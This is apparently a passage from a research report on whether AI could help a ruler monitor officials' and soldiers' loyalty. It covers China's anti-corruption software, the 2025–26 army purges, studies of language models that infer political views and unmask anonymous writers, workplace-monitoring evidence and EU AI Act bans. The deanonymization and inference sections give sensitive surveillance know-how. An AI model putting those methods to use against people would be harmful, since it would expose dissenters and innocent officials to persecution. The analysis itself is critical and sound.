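Software detects corruption much more easily than political disloyalty. A bribe leaves a payment, a house or a car that inspectors can confirm before they train the next model, but an official's willingness to refuse an order may leave no evidence. An official can also be corrupt but loyal, or honest but willing to refuse orders. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, suggests that the officials Xi has promoted may be even greedier and more reckless than their predecessors.

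Evidence of corruption can make people obey. A colonel who gains 10 units from stalling will stall if she has only a one in ten chance of losing 50, because her expected loss is 5. Inspectors can change this if they have proof that she once took a bribe and will prosecute her for it only if she causes trouble. If prison would raise her total loss to 150, her expected loss becomes 15 and she obeys, even though the inspectors are no better at detecting stalling.

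Zero Trust could have served this purpose well, because most of the people it caught stayed in their jobs and their superiors knew what they had done. There is no evidence that anybody used the results as a threat, and a warning is a normal punishment for a minor offence. Still, a party that knows about many offences can choose which to punish, and it can remove a suspected opponent for corruption without proving disloyalty. Some people have faced charges of both, including, according to Kam, a former justice minister, a former agriculture minister and a former national sports chief.

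This kind of pressure fails against people with nothing to hide, and an officer who would refuse an unlawful order on principle may never have taken a bribe. Frequent investigations can also cause the passivity that the CCDI complains about, because officials who fear that any decision might later look corrupt have good reason to avoid making decisions.

### AI in the army's political work

China's army already employs political officers to keep it loyal. They lead units jointly with the military commanders, have a large say in personnel matters and give soldiers ideological training, according to the US Army's T2COM (2025). The job depends heavily on personal contact. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, cites articles in the army's newspaper that describe reaching ordinary soldiers and dealing with their concerns as a basic test of a political officer's competence.

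The army is also buying AI, but apparently for other purposes. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that the army had sought tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents over six months. Military researchers want to use the models for command, reconnaissance, drones and electronic warfare. Logistics is another frequent subject in the army's official media, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. Cheung and Lau mention no purchase for political work, but the army could buy such software secretly or adapt a model it already has.

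The methods that the army does describe rely on people. Revised rules for party inspections in the armed forces took effect in February 2025, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #2* (2025). An April 2026 article in a newspaper of China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) says that senior party committees in the army had been reviewing the results of an "ideological clean-up". One of its headings is a pledge to keep guns in the hands of people who are loyal to the party and reliable.

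### The purges of 2025 and 2026

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of China's most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, for suspected violations of discipline and law. Zhang was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces, and Liu was chief of its joint staff. *China Monitor #3* (2026), published by the CECC, a commission of the US Congress, calls the reasons for their removal "apparently political".

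In 2022 the party appointed or reappointed six officers to serve under Xi on the commission. By the end of January 2026, it had expelled three of them and was investigating Zhang and Liu. Only Zhang Shengmin remained, a discipline official whom the party had promoted to vice chairman in 2025, as ORCA (2026), an Indian research group, notes. Miao Hua, one of the men expelled in October 2025, had run the department in charge of the army's political work.

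None of these accounts credits AI with finding any of the generals. Kam discusses both the army purges and the new anti-corruption software but does not say that one led to the other. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) concludes that no outsider knows precisely why the January purge happened. It advises caution about rumours that Zhang Youxia had plotted a coup, resisted plans to invade Taiwan or leaked nuclear secrets.

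The purged officers had passed decades of vetting, and Xi had accepted them for the highest posts only a few years earlier. His supporters could present the purges as a success for the existing monitoring, since it reached even the most powerful officers. If those officers were disloyal or corrupt all along, though, the earlier vetting failed for the most important posts. If they became so after 2022, even an accurate judgment that year would have gone out of date. They may also have been loyal, in which case Xi removed experienced commanders by mistake. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and Xi may not know either, because removing a general doesn't reveal what he would have done.

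Purges may also make any future software less reliable. An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force argues that China is turning to AI to make up for the commanders it has lost, while political pressure distorts the data the AI depends on. Loyalty monitoring would have the same problem, because officers who have just seen their superiors disappear are likely to praise the leadership in their reports whatever they think. A model trained on those reports would learn mainly how officers write when they are afraid.

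### Officials who do not want to be watched

The people under surveillance can stall on orders to provide data, as they can on any other order. In Xiushui county, Jiangxi province, a discipline official who worked on Zero Trust said that no government officials were willing to hand over the necessary data. Wang and Li described the same problem in 2026, with departments unwilling to share their records or sharing only some of them. Incompatible data formats make stalling easier, because an office can blame them for a delay it wanted anyway.

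However, a determined central government could surely force local offices to open their files, given that Xi can remove the army's top generals. The official in Xiushui added that people usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Zero Trust was also an experiment that counties had joined voluntarily and could leave, whereas the present programme has the support of Xi and the CCDI. In Zhejiang, the provincial discipline commission worked with the planning authority to settle the technical standards for the bidding system, and set up a laboratory to bring AI into it.

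This reply is convincing about access to data, but less so about its quality. Officials can comply by sending records that are late, incomplete or wrong, and comparing databases will expose only some of the gaps. They could also still use the law as an excuse. A law professor Yang interviewed in 2026 was still asking for clearer limits on the use of such technology and protection against its abuse.

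Resistance can also influence whom the systems watch. Wang and Li cite an estimate that 48.3 per cent of big-data supervision deals with areas such as poverty relief and petty local corruption. Catching a village official who claims a dead man's pension harms few powerful people. In *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, Xiong praises Zhejiang's system for policing the powerful rather than ordinary citizens, but the only official named in public accounts of the system is a manager of state assets. Generals and senior officials in the capital are best placed to lead a coup, but the builders of Zero Trust kept it in remote counties partly to avoid provoking people with that kind of power.

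## Language models that infer political attitudes from writing

Bank records can expose a bribe, but an official's writing may reveal more about what they think of the ruler. A language model learns from vast amounts of text which words tend to go together, and it can often guess things about writers that they never mention. Researchers have tested this mostly on the public's online posts, but the results give some idea of what a state could learn from its employees' emails and old social media posts.

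An invented post shows how such a guess works: "Handover ran late again, so I missed the tram and walked home along the canal. Three more nights, then I'm sleeping until Sunday." The writer doesn't name a job. If one in ten people on this forum works in a hospital, the odds that the writer does are 1 to 9 before anyone reads the post. Suppose the word "handover" is four times as common in hospital workers' posts as in other people's, talk of working nights is five times as common, and posting at 8.40 in the morning, as this writer did, is twice as common. Multiplying the starting odds by all three figures gives 40 to 9, or a probability of 82 per cent. The strongest cue alone, the talk of working nights, would have given only 36 per cent.

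This sum counts one fact twice, because people who work nights often post in the morning. Without the time of posting, the probability is 69 per cent. A language model draws on many associations of this kind learned in training, including some of the ways cues overlap, rather than working through such a sum. Someone using a language model can ask it a question without first deciding what it should count, which PRODIGAL's designers had to do for their software.

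### Personal details in Reddit comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested nine models on 520 public profiles from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers first spent about 112 hours reading the profiles' 5,814 comments and labelling whatever they could infer about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4, the best model, matched 85.5 per cent of the labels with its first guess and 95.2 per cent with one of its top three guesses. It cost about a hundredth as much as the human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

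In an example the researchers wrote to resemble the real comments, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make these turns.

The labels were the researchers' own judgments, so the scores measure agreement with careful readers rather than with facts supplied by the users. But those readers, unlike the models, could see which forum each comment came from and search the web. None of the eight attributes was political.

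### Guessing a party from posts about other things

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats. They used 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The researchers excluded comments from those two forums. GPT-4o guessed the writer's party from each remaining text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then determined each writer's party by majority vote among the texts on which the model was most confident.

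The table gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate and precision. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Best older classifier, one text at a time | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, one text at a time | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, a user's non-political texts together | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, a user's political texts together | 0.75 | 0.83 |

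On a single text, GPT-4o was only slightly better than older software that the researchers had trained for the task. Most of its advantage came from combining many texts by the same person. When Reddit comments were combined this way, the non-political ones revealed almost as much as the political ones. Religion, economics and science were more revealing than sport, music and fashion, although names such as Tesla and Taylor Swift also helped because Americans now associate them with one political side. GPT-4o's performance also rose with its confidence, from no better than chance on the texts where it was least confident to a score above 0.8 where it was most confident.

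GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, was somewhat less accurate than GPT-4o but still more accurate than chance.

Other traces, such as the advertisements a person sees, reveal less about their politics. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of the advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers had seen on Facebook and asked it which of five political groups each person preferred. It was right 41.6 per cent of the time. Answering "Labor" every time would have done almost as well, because 37 per cent of the volunteers preferred Labor. The researchers instead compared the model with guesses drawn from the national distribution of voters, which were right about 20 per cent of the time, but the volunteers were not typical Australians.

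Faces are also a weak guide to political views. *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.22 between an algorithm's predictions from 591 standardised photographs and the political views of the people pictured, after controlling for age, gender and ethnicity. The predictions therefore account for about 5 per cent of the variation in views. Human raters did about as well.

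### Finding the owner of an anonymous account

An official who avoids talking about politics at work may have posted political opinions online under a false name. In that case, only the account's owner has to be inferred, because the posts already state the official's views.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built software that summarises what an account reveals about its owner, searches for similar profiles, compares the best candidates closely, and rates its confidence in the match. In one test, it started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after the researchers had removed names and links from the accounts. When set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, the software found 45 per cent of the people. An older method that compared lists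 of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 per cent.

All 987 of those people had an account on the forum, but a ministry could not assume the same of its staff. At these rates, the software makes about one wrong match for every 220 people it looks for. If a ministry employs 10,000 people and only 100 of them have an account, the software would find 45 of the 100. It would also make about 46 wrong matches, assuming it errs as often with people who have no account, so about half of the officials it named would be innocent.

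Newer models can sometimes recognise a writer from a single text without searching for anything. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, yet the model named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. It gave the correct username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69 per cent for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2 per cent for users with none.

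Most junior officers have published too little for a model to know their style from its training. But a ministry has a list of possible authors, which makes identifying the right one much easier. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55 to 76 per cent. Language models can also tell closely related experts apart to some extent. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), they picked the right author from such a group 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for human researchers under the same conditions. A ministry could also supply years of each employee's memos for comparison.

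Having anonymous writing traced to them is probably a greater danger to officials than better guesses about their hidden views, because openly political statements are easy to classify. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that a Llama model distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning statements with 98 per cent accuracy on one set and 84.5 per cent on another.

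### The trouble with learning from people who are not hiding

Researchers measure a model's accuracy against the right answer for each person, called the ground truth, which they usually get from people who disclose it willingly. The Debate.org users that Lee and colleagues studied had published their party. The Reddit users had won approval from fellow partisans, and five people who read samples of their comments identified their party correctly 85 per cent of the time on average. *Consuming Values* (2026) predicts social and political stances from card spending, but its training data come from people whose donations had already revealed their views.

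Critics inside a ministry have strong reasons to avoid words that would reveal their views. Officials also do much of their writing in official language, which makes them all sound alike. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes two sample answers about the politics of someone who had been talking to a chatbot. One was that the person had a "practical, centrist mindset", inferred from their careful, professional manner. The other was that the conversation had not touched on politics and gave no basis for a guess. The second answer is better, but a security service that wants a score for every officer may prefer a system that always gives one.

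The service could train a model on critics it has already caught. Those critics would tend to be the worst at hiding their views, so the model would learn to find careless critics. Researchers might get better data after a regime falls, by comparing what officials wrote under it with what they say afterward. But anyone who served the old government would then have a reason to claim they had opposed it all along.

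Lermen and colleagues face a milder version of this problem, since people who link their accounts to their real names may not care much about anonymity. They accept that their software would find fewer of the people who do care, but argue that it should not make more wrong matches. That seems reasonable for identity, where a match is right or wrong and an investigator can often check it, but less convincing for loyalty. If critics have learned to sound enthusiastic, the officers who grumble openly may be those who feel secure because everyone knows they are loyal, and a model trained on open critics would flag those officers.

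### Party, ruler and refusal

The studies above give good evidence only about inferring which party someone prefers, and mainly for Americans who are open about it. What an officer thinks of the ruler is a separate question, and so is whether the officer would refuse a particular order.

None of these papers tested whether a model can detect a hidden attitude to a ruler. Party preference is a poor substitute, because people can support a party and despise its leader. It may be useless in a one-party state such as China, where every general whom Xi Jinping has purged belonged to the Communist Party.

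None of these studies tested whether writing predicts refusal. A test would require soldiers' writing from before an order to use force and a record of who then refused. Such orders are rare, and the charges against South Korea's General Kang suggest that even an officer who objects in advance may obey.

An officer's party preference can be a poor predictor of whether that officer would refuse an order. In an example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 officers privately favour the opposition and the other 700 support the ruler's party. If the ruler orders the arrest of lawmakers, 30 per cent of the opposition supporters and 15 per cent of the ruler's supporters would refuse. Of these 195 refusers, 105 support the ruler's party. A model that correctly classifies four in five officers on each side, roughly GPT-4o's accuracy on Reddit, would flag 380 of the 1,000 as opposition supporters.

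| Officers | Number | Would refuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 195 | 19.5% |
| Flagged | 380 | 93 | 24.5% |
| Not flagged | 620 | 102 | 16.5% |

The ruler would lower the risk of refusal only from 19.5 to 16.5 per cent by choosing a commander whom the model had not flagged. Knowing every officer's party with certainty would lower it only to 15 per cent. The gain would be larger in a country where party loyalty decides nearly everything, including whether an officer thinks an order is lawful. But many officers refuse because of what they are ordered to do, and a better estimate of their party will not identify them.

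### When people write guardedly

Several of these studies also measured the effect of disguising a text. Staab and colleagues used commercial software to remove place names, dates, organisations and similar details. Desai and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to make the author's style less recognisable.

| What the model had to guess | Study | Original text | Disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|
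| Where a Reddit user lives | Staab and colleagues | 86% | 55% |
| Who wrote a Reddit comment | Desai and colleagues | 17% | 10% |
| Who wrote a private peer review | Desai and colleagues | about 41% | about 15% |
| Who wrote a research paper | Desai and colleagues | 35% | 31% |

Disguising the writing lowered the models' accuracy in every case, but never to zero. In the Reddit profiles that Staab and colleagues studied, it worked best where a comment had more or less stated the personal detail, and accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent. For the details that human readers had found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69 to 62 per cent, because the remaining clues were in the phrasing and the situation described.

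People are also bad at judging what their writing reveals about them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short invented comments and asked which personal details a model could infer. Their guesses were only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote the comments to prevent a model from inferring the detail, they succeeded 28 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT succeeded more often.

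These results suggest that a careful official may still reveal their age, their home town or that they own an anonymous account. They are much weaker evidence that a model can infer concealed political views, which neither Staab and colleagues nor the study of rewritten comments included. The experiments also started with texts that already contained the clue. An official who fears prison may never write about politics at all, and the model then has to rely on indirect associations, like those in the posts about sport or fashion where GPT-4o did worst.

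### What officers wrote before they enlisted

Defenders of monitoring can reply that this caution comes too late. A lieutenant who has written nothing political since joining the army may have argued about politics online every night at age 17, and a state that can find those arguments can analyze them instead of the lieutenant's emails.

Lermen and colleagues divided the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, a year apart, and mixed the later sets with those of 5,000 other people. Their software correctly matched about a third of the users, and 99 per cent of the matches it made were right. An older method based on which forums people used matched almost nobody. This is some evidence that people's interests and writing habits stay recognisable for at least a year, if they write a lot. Deleting old posts may not help, because existing models keep what they have already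 learned from them, as Desai and colleagues point out.

The reply is strongest for recruitment. A state loses far less by turning away a promising applicant than by dismissing a trained pilot, so a ruler who weighs the losses as in the Turkish example could reject applicants on very weak evidence. This could keep many people who might refuse orders out of the army without anyone accusing them of disloyalty.

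This kind of inference is weaker for the officers a ruler has to worry about now. A colonel who is 45 in 2026 turned 18 in 1999, before most people had any social media to post on. For younger officers, a year is also much shorter than a career. Software might prove that a major wrote an angry post 15 years ago, but not that the major still agrees with it. Attitudes can also change quickly, as the mood of Leipzig's police and militia did within days.

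Screening would also change what future applicants write. If families learn that the army reads teenagers' posts, those who want a military career for their children will teach them to praise the government online. Preference falsification would then begin at school, and applicants' old posts would be no better a guide to their real views than the emails.

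## Companies that monitor their employees

Companies sometimes let researchers measure how monitoring changes the people being monitored, which armies rarely do. A Chinese car maker and a German bakery chain have varied monitoring at random, which makes its effects easier to identify. Employers also try to predict events that resemble disloyalty, such as a union drive or a resignation.

Hayes, Northup and Richardson (2025), in *Workplace Monitoring*, surveyed nearly 38,000 workers in 34 markets, and almost a third said their employer watched them constantly. Those workers also reported more stress and lower productivity. The survey did not separate AI from other kinds of monitoring. Some of these workers may be wrong about how closely they are watched, but a mistaken belief can still change what they do.

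The methods companies use to monitor employees are easier to document than how common they are. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, a review from August 2026, lists cameras, activity sensors, social media checks, monitoring of emails and phone calls, and software that analyses users' behaviour. Some employers also monitor personal phones that connect to company systems. The review examines cases in which employers monitored employees beyond the purpose they had stated.

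### Which stores might form a union

In April 2020 Business Insider revealed that Whole Foods, an American grocery chain owned by Amazon, was using a tool to score its 510 stores on the risk that their workers would unionize. The tool combined more than two dozen measures into each score and showed the scores on a map. Business Insider had seen documents about the tool and spoken to at least five people who knew about it, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon's Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*.

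The Verge's *Whole Foods is Reportedly Using a Heat Map to Track Stores* (2020) lists three groups of inputs to the heat map: risks outside the store, risks inside it, and how its staff felt. The inputs included staff turnover, employee "loyalty", calls to a human resources tip line, safety violations and the distance to a union office. *Solidarity and diversity* (2020), a forum post quoting Business Insider, adds that the stores at higher risk had lower pay, less racial diversity and higher sales.

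Whole Foods said that spotting stores likely to unionize let it send them resources early, according to Inverse's *Whole Foods is tracking which stores are most likely to unionize*. The company has not published a test of its risk map's accuracy, and even it would find such a test difficult. Workers at a Philadelphia store voted for a union in January 2025, the first to do so since Amazon bought the chain in 2017. Suppose the map had marked the riskiest tenth of stores in 2020, 51 in all, including the Philadelphia store. The other 50 would have looked like false alarms for almost five years, but some of them may have stayed out of a union because the company sent help, or managers, in time. A ruler who transfers the officers of a suspect battalion has the same difficulty telling whether the transfer prevented disloyalty or the suspicion was wrong.

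Amazon also considered a broader tool. Rutgers' *Leaked confidential Amazon memo reveals new software track unions* describes a request for staff and money to map about 40 data sets. Around half concerned unions or matters such as compulsory overtime and safety incidents. The request is evidence of what Amazon wanted to know, but not that the software could predict anything.

The Whole Foods map scored stores rather than individual workers, and workers could not fake most of the data it used. A government could score regiments the same way, using late pay, desertions, and the number of soldiers who come from the city where they may have to face a crowd. Soldiers could not change these figures by praising the ruler in their messages. Such a map might help a ruler decide which regiment to keep in its barracks, though it would not identify which soldier would refuse orders first.

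### Reading messages for mood and risk

Aware, an American company, sells software that analyses employees' messages on Slack, Microsoft Teams, Zoom and similar services. In *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* (CNBC, 2024), Field reported that Aware named those four companies as customers, along with T-Mobile, Nestlé and AstraZeneca. Aware's chief executive said that it was "always tracking real-time employee sentiment", according to TurnTo23's *Is your company using AI to monitor you while you work*. He presented the software, which also tracks "toxicity", as a way to follow morale without waiting for an annual survey.

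The customer list gives little information about how employers use the software. *Companies monitor employees' private messages* (2024) quotes CNBC's reporting, which includes replies from two of the employers. Delta said it used the analytics to follow trends and sentiment and to gather feedback. AstraZeneca said it used only a product for finding records in legal cases, and did not analyse sentiment or toxicity.

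These accounts come from the vendor and its customers, and none measures how often the software judges a message correctly. An employer could partly test the software by comparing each department's score with an anonymous staff survey. A ministry whose officials doubt that any survey is anonymous would have nothing reliable to compare the scores with.

Other vendors advertise abilities closer to loyalty monitoring. OODA Loop's *Military AI's Next Frontier*, a summary of an opinion piece, describes tools that defence contractors first developed for intelligence work and a few dozen companies now sell to employers. These tools may be able to identify union organisers, leakers and critics of the company. The piece leaves open whether they are as powerful as their sellers claim.

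### Predicting who will quit

Software that predicts resignations usually uses personnel records, such as pay, overtime, distance from home and time since the last promotion. In 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said the company's system was 95 per cent accurate at predicting which employees were about to leave. That figure means little without the share of employees who left. If 5 per cent leave in a given period, a program that predicts nobody will leave is also 95 per cent accurate.

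Many published models for predicting which employees will leave use a dataset that IBM released for practice. It contains 1,470 invented employees, 237 of whom leave, so predicting that everyone stays would be right 84 per cent of the time. Because the data is invented, high scores on it are weak evidence that a model would work on real employees. The same is true of high scores on the invented companies that researchers use to test software for catching disloyal insiders.

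Real employers could run much better tests, because people quit often. At the Chinese car maker, about a quarter of new workers left within ten days. If software predicted these departures with the same error rates as the National Research Council's sensitive polygraph setting, 62.5 per cent of the workers it flagged would leave. In the council's example, only 0.5 per cent of the people flagged were spies. The company would also know within two weeks whether the predictions were right.

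### What monitoring does to work and stress

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, find that electronic monitoring has little effect on average performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of a paper published in 2023, covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

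| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Breaking workplace rules | – | 0.09 |

Neither figure for performance differs reliably from zero. The effects on stress are reliable but small. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences in stress between people. Ravid and colleagues also found no consistent benefit for performance in the published version of their paper.

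König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, suggests that the average effects of monitoring may be so small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. For example, Siegel and colleagues found a correlation with stress of 0.27 when monitoring came with feedback, compared with −0.02 without it. Monitoring had no effect on stress in laboratory studies, while the correlation in field studies was 0.16. This may be because someone who puts pegs in a box for five minutes in a laboratory doesn't depend for their wages on the computer recording their speed.

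*Money or Monitoring* (2025) describes an experiment in which a car maker increased its checks on new workers. Researchers randomly chose some of 79 small production-line stations for extra visits from a monitoring team. Stations normally received about 11 visits a week from various staff, and the experiment added 0.76. Managers' ratings of the workers rose by 3.1 points from an average of 81.3. Quality and safety seem to have improved, but production and hours worked did not change significantly.

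The extra visits also made workers 12.5 per cent less likely to still be with the company at the end of the year. The mix of stronger and weaker workers among those who left did not differ significantly from the mix among those who left the other stations, so there is no sign that the extra monitoring drove out poor workers in particular. Recruiting, training and equipping a replacement cost 2,193 yuan, or about $300, and even at that price the extra monitoring cost the company more than it gained. The monitors were people who could explain a mistake on the spot, so software that only reports to a superior might improve the work less.

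*Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of reducing monitoring at a bakery chain. The researchers first asked employees which of the chain's paper checklists wasted the most time. The company then dropped two of the most disliked in a random half of its 145 stores. Sales rose by 2.7 per cent, with no measurable rise in theft or wasted food. Employees reported more trust and commitment, and far fewer store managers left. But more unskilled workers left, perhaps because they had found the checklists helpful.

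Before the experiment, regional managers had predicted which stores would benefit. Sales rose by 5 per cent in those stores and did not change in the others. The company later abolished one checklist everywhere and brought back the other, which helped to coordinate baking. So the same form of control can help in one place and do harm in another, and people close to the work may know where it helps.

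The effect of monitoring can also depend on how the employer explains it. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) reports a randomised trial on an online labour market in which digital surveillance had no significant average effect on workers' performance. But workers produced less when the employer introduced or removed surveillance without citing their performance as the reason. A secret police force can seldom explain why it is watching one officer and not another.

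### Honesty and responsibility under surveillance

Monitoring can also make people less honest. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those under monitoring were more likely to ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This may be because employers monitor people who already misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees a series of tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who thought they were under surveillance cheated more.

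Thiel and colleagues attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct and being more inclined to hold the person in charge responsible. Treating them fairly reduced the effect. The article by Thiel and colleagues gives no effect sizes, but Siegel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.09, which suggests that the effect is usually small. That correlation comes from only 11 samples, in which employees described their own or their colleagues' behaviour. Thiel and colleagues also accept that monitoring can prevent specific offences, such as theft by restaurant staff, when punishment follows quickly.

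People seem to dislike being monitored by software more than being monitored by other people. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,195 people in total. In two of them, students invented attractions for a theme park during a video call while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched. The feed was really an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. When the students then worked alone, those who believed an AI was watching performed worse. They also criticised the surveillance more.

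The experiments compared AI with human monitoring, so they do not show what would have happened without any monitoring. In the largest experiment, people resisted AI monitoring less when its stated purpose was to help them improve. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) suggests being open about the rules, so that people see software as replacing a human monitor instead of adding to one. A ruler who disclosed the rules would also be showing disloyal officers how to avoid detection.

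### What this suggests about officers

The car workers improved on quality and safety but not on output, and monitored officials may similarly improve only on what the ministry checks. Officials can also stall while following the rules. Colonel Kim Moon-sang delayed the helicopters in Seoul by applying the ordinary rules on airspace, and a program that checked whether he followed procedure would have rated him fully compliant. Given the students' poorer performance, officers under AI monitoring might also show less initiative, which would hurt an army more in war than in peacetime.

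A weaker sense of responsibility could help a ruler. Thiel and colleagues found that it led people to cheat, but it might also lead a soldier to carry out an order he thinks is wrong, because he holds the person watching him responsible. In the rule V > p × L, monitoring would then reduce V, the value of refusing, as well as raise p, the chance of punishment. The same soldier might steal more fuel and refuse fewer orders. Nobody has tested this on soldiers, and an online task with a cash prize is very different from facing a crowd in the street.

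Resentment should work in the opposite direction by raising V, but it matters less when the punishment is harsh. Suppose an employee gains 1 unit from working slowly and would lose only 5 if dismissed, because other jobs are available. New software raises the chance of detection from one in ten to three in ten, so her expected punishment rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and she should start working properly. But if the software annoys her enough to raise V from 1 to 2, she keeps working slowly. The colonel, who gains 10 from stalling and would lose 50, faces an expected punishment of 15 under the same software, so she stops stalling even if resentment raises her V to 13. Workplace studies therefore probably overstate how often monitoring would backfire under a harsh regime on an ordinary day.

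The evidence from companies may understate the danger on an unusual day. In the earlier example, where the military police can punish only one refuser, a soldier to whom refusing is worth 10 joins in once five others have refused. If resentment of the monitoring raises that value to 13, the soldier joins in after only three, because a one in four chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 12.5. The ruler would see perfect obedience until the first few refusals, and then obedience would collapse faster than it would without the resentment.

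Employees who resent monitoring can leave, as the car workers did, and the company loses its most unhappy people along with some good ones. Conscripts and officers on long contracts have to stay, so an army keeps its resentful members and arms them. Employees can also sue or organise. At the bakery chain, cooperation with the works council, which represents employees, helped the researchers get high response rates to most of their surveys, and the company acted on the results. An officer who complains about loyalty monitoring may be rated a greater risk for complaining.

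The price of software probably carries over best from companies to governments, since a model needs about as much computing to read a colonel's email as a cashier's. The cost of losing people doesn't carry over, because a car worker takes ten days to train and a fighter pilot takes years. Monitoring may well have some of the same effects in a ministry, such as more stress, but there is little reason to expect them to be the same size.

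Companies' tests of accuracy can be used in an army only for events that are common in both. An army could check each year whether software had correctly predicted who would desert, fail to report for duty or leave at the end of a contract, but mutinies are too rare to check this way. Predicting who wants to leave would not necessarily identify a captain who would refuse an unlawful order, since he might stay because he fears who would replace him.

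## Legal bans on inferring workers' emotions and political opinions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some of the tools that public employers and companies might use to find out what their staff feel or believe. The bans largely leave out written text and the armed forces, so they cover little of the monitoring that a ruler would find most useful. American law has no equivalent ban, though it limits the files that federal agencies may keep on people's opinions.

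### What the EU forbids

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act forbids selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education. Article 5(1)(g) forbids systems that categorise individuals by inferring their political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, race, sexual orientation or sex life from biometric data. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or movements, such as the shape of a face or the rhythm of typing. The second ban applies in all settings, but it allows the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

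Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), software that notes that an employee is smiling does not infer an emotion, but software that concludes the employee is happy does. The ban still applies if the result is called an "attitude". An airline may use software to detect pilot fatigue, because that is a physical state. The Hefei loyalty device would probably break the ban on inferring workers' emotions if a civilian ministry in the EU used it on its staff, since its makers spoke of measuring gratitude from bodily signals.

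A commander may care more about what soldiers intend to do than about what they feel. The Commission thinks the ban covers intentions too, because the act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives a narrower interpretation, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

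The workplace ban exempts medical and safety uses, such as therapy. A ministry might argue that an angry officer with a gun is a safety risk, although the act's preamble limits the exemption to systems sold "strictly" for those purposes. The guidelines also seem to allow emotion recognition in staff training if the results do not reach the personnel department or affect promotion. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the act itself contains no exemption for training.

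A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its annual revenue, whichever is greater, according to IAPP's *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect*. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, so a ministry may face a smaller fine or none. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), nobody had reported a formal enforcement action under Article 5 by April 2026.

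The EU amended the act in July 2026 but left both bans in place. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

### The scientific objection

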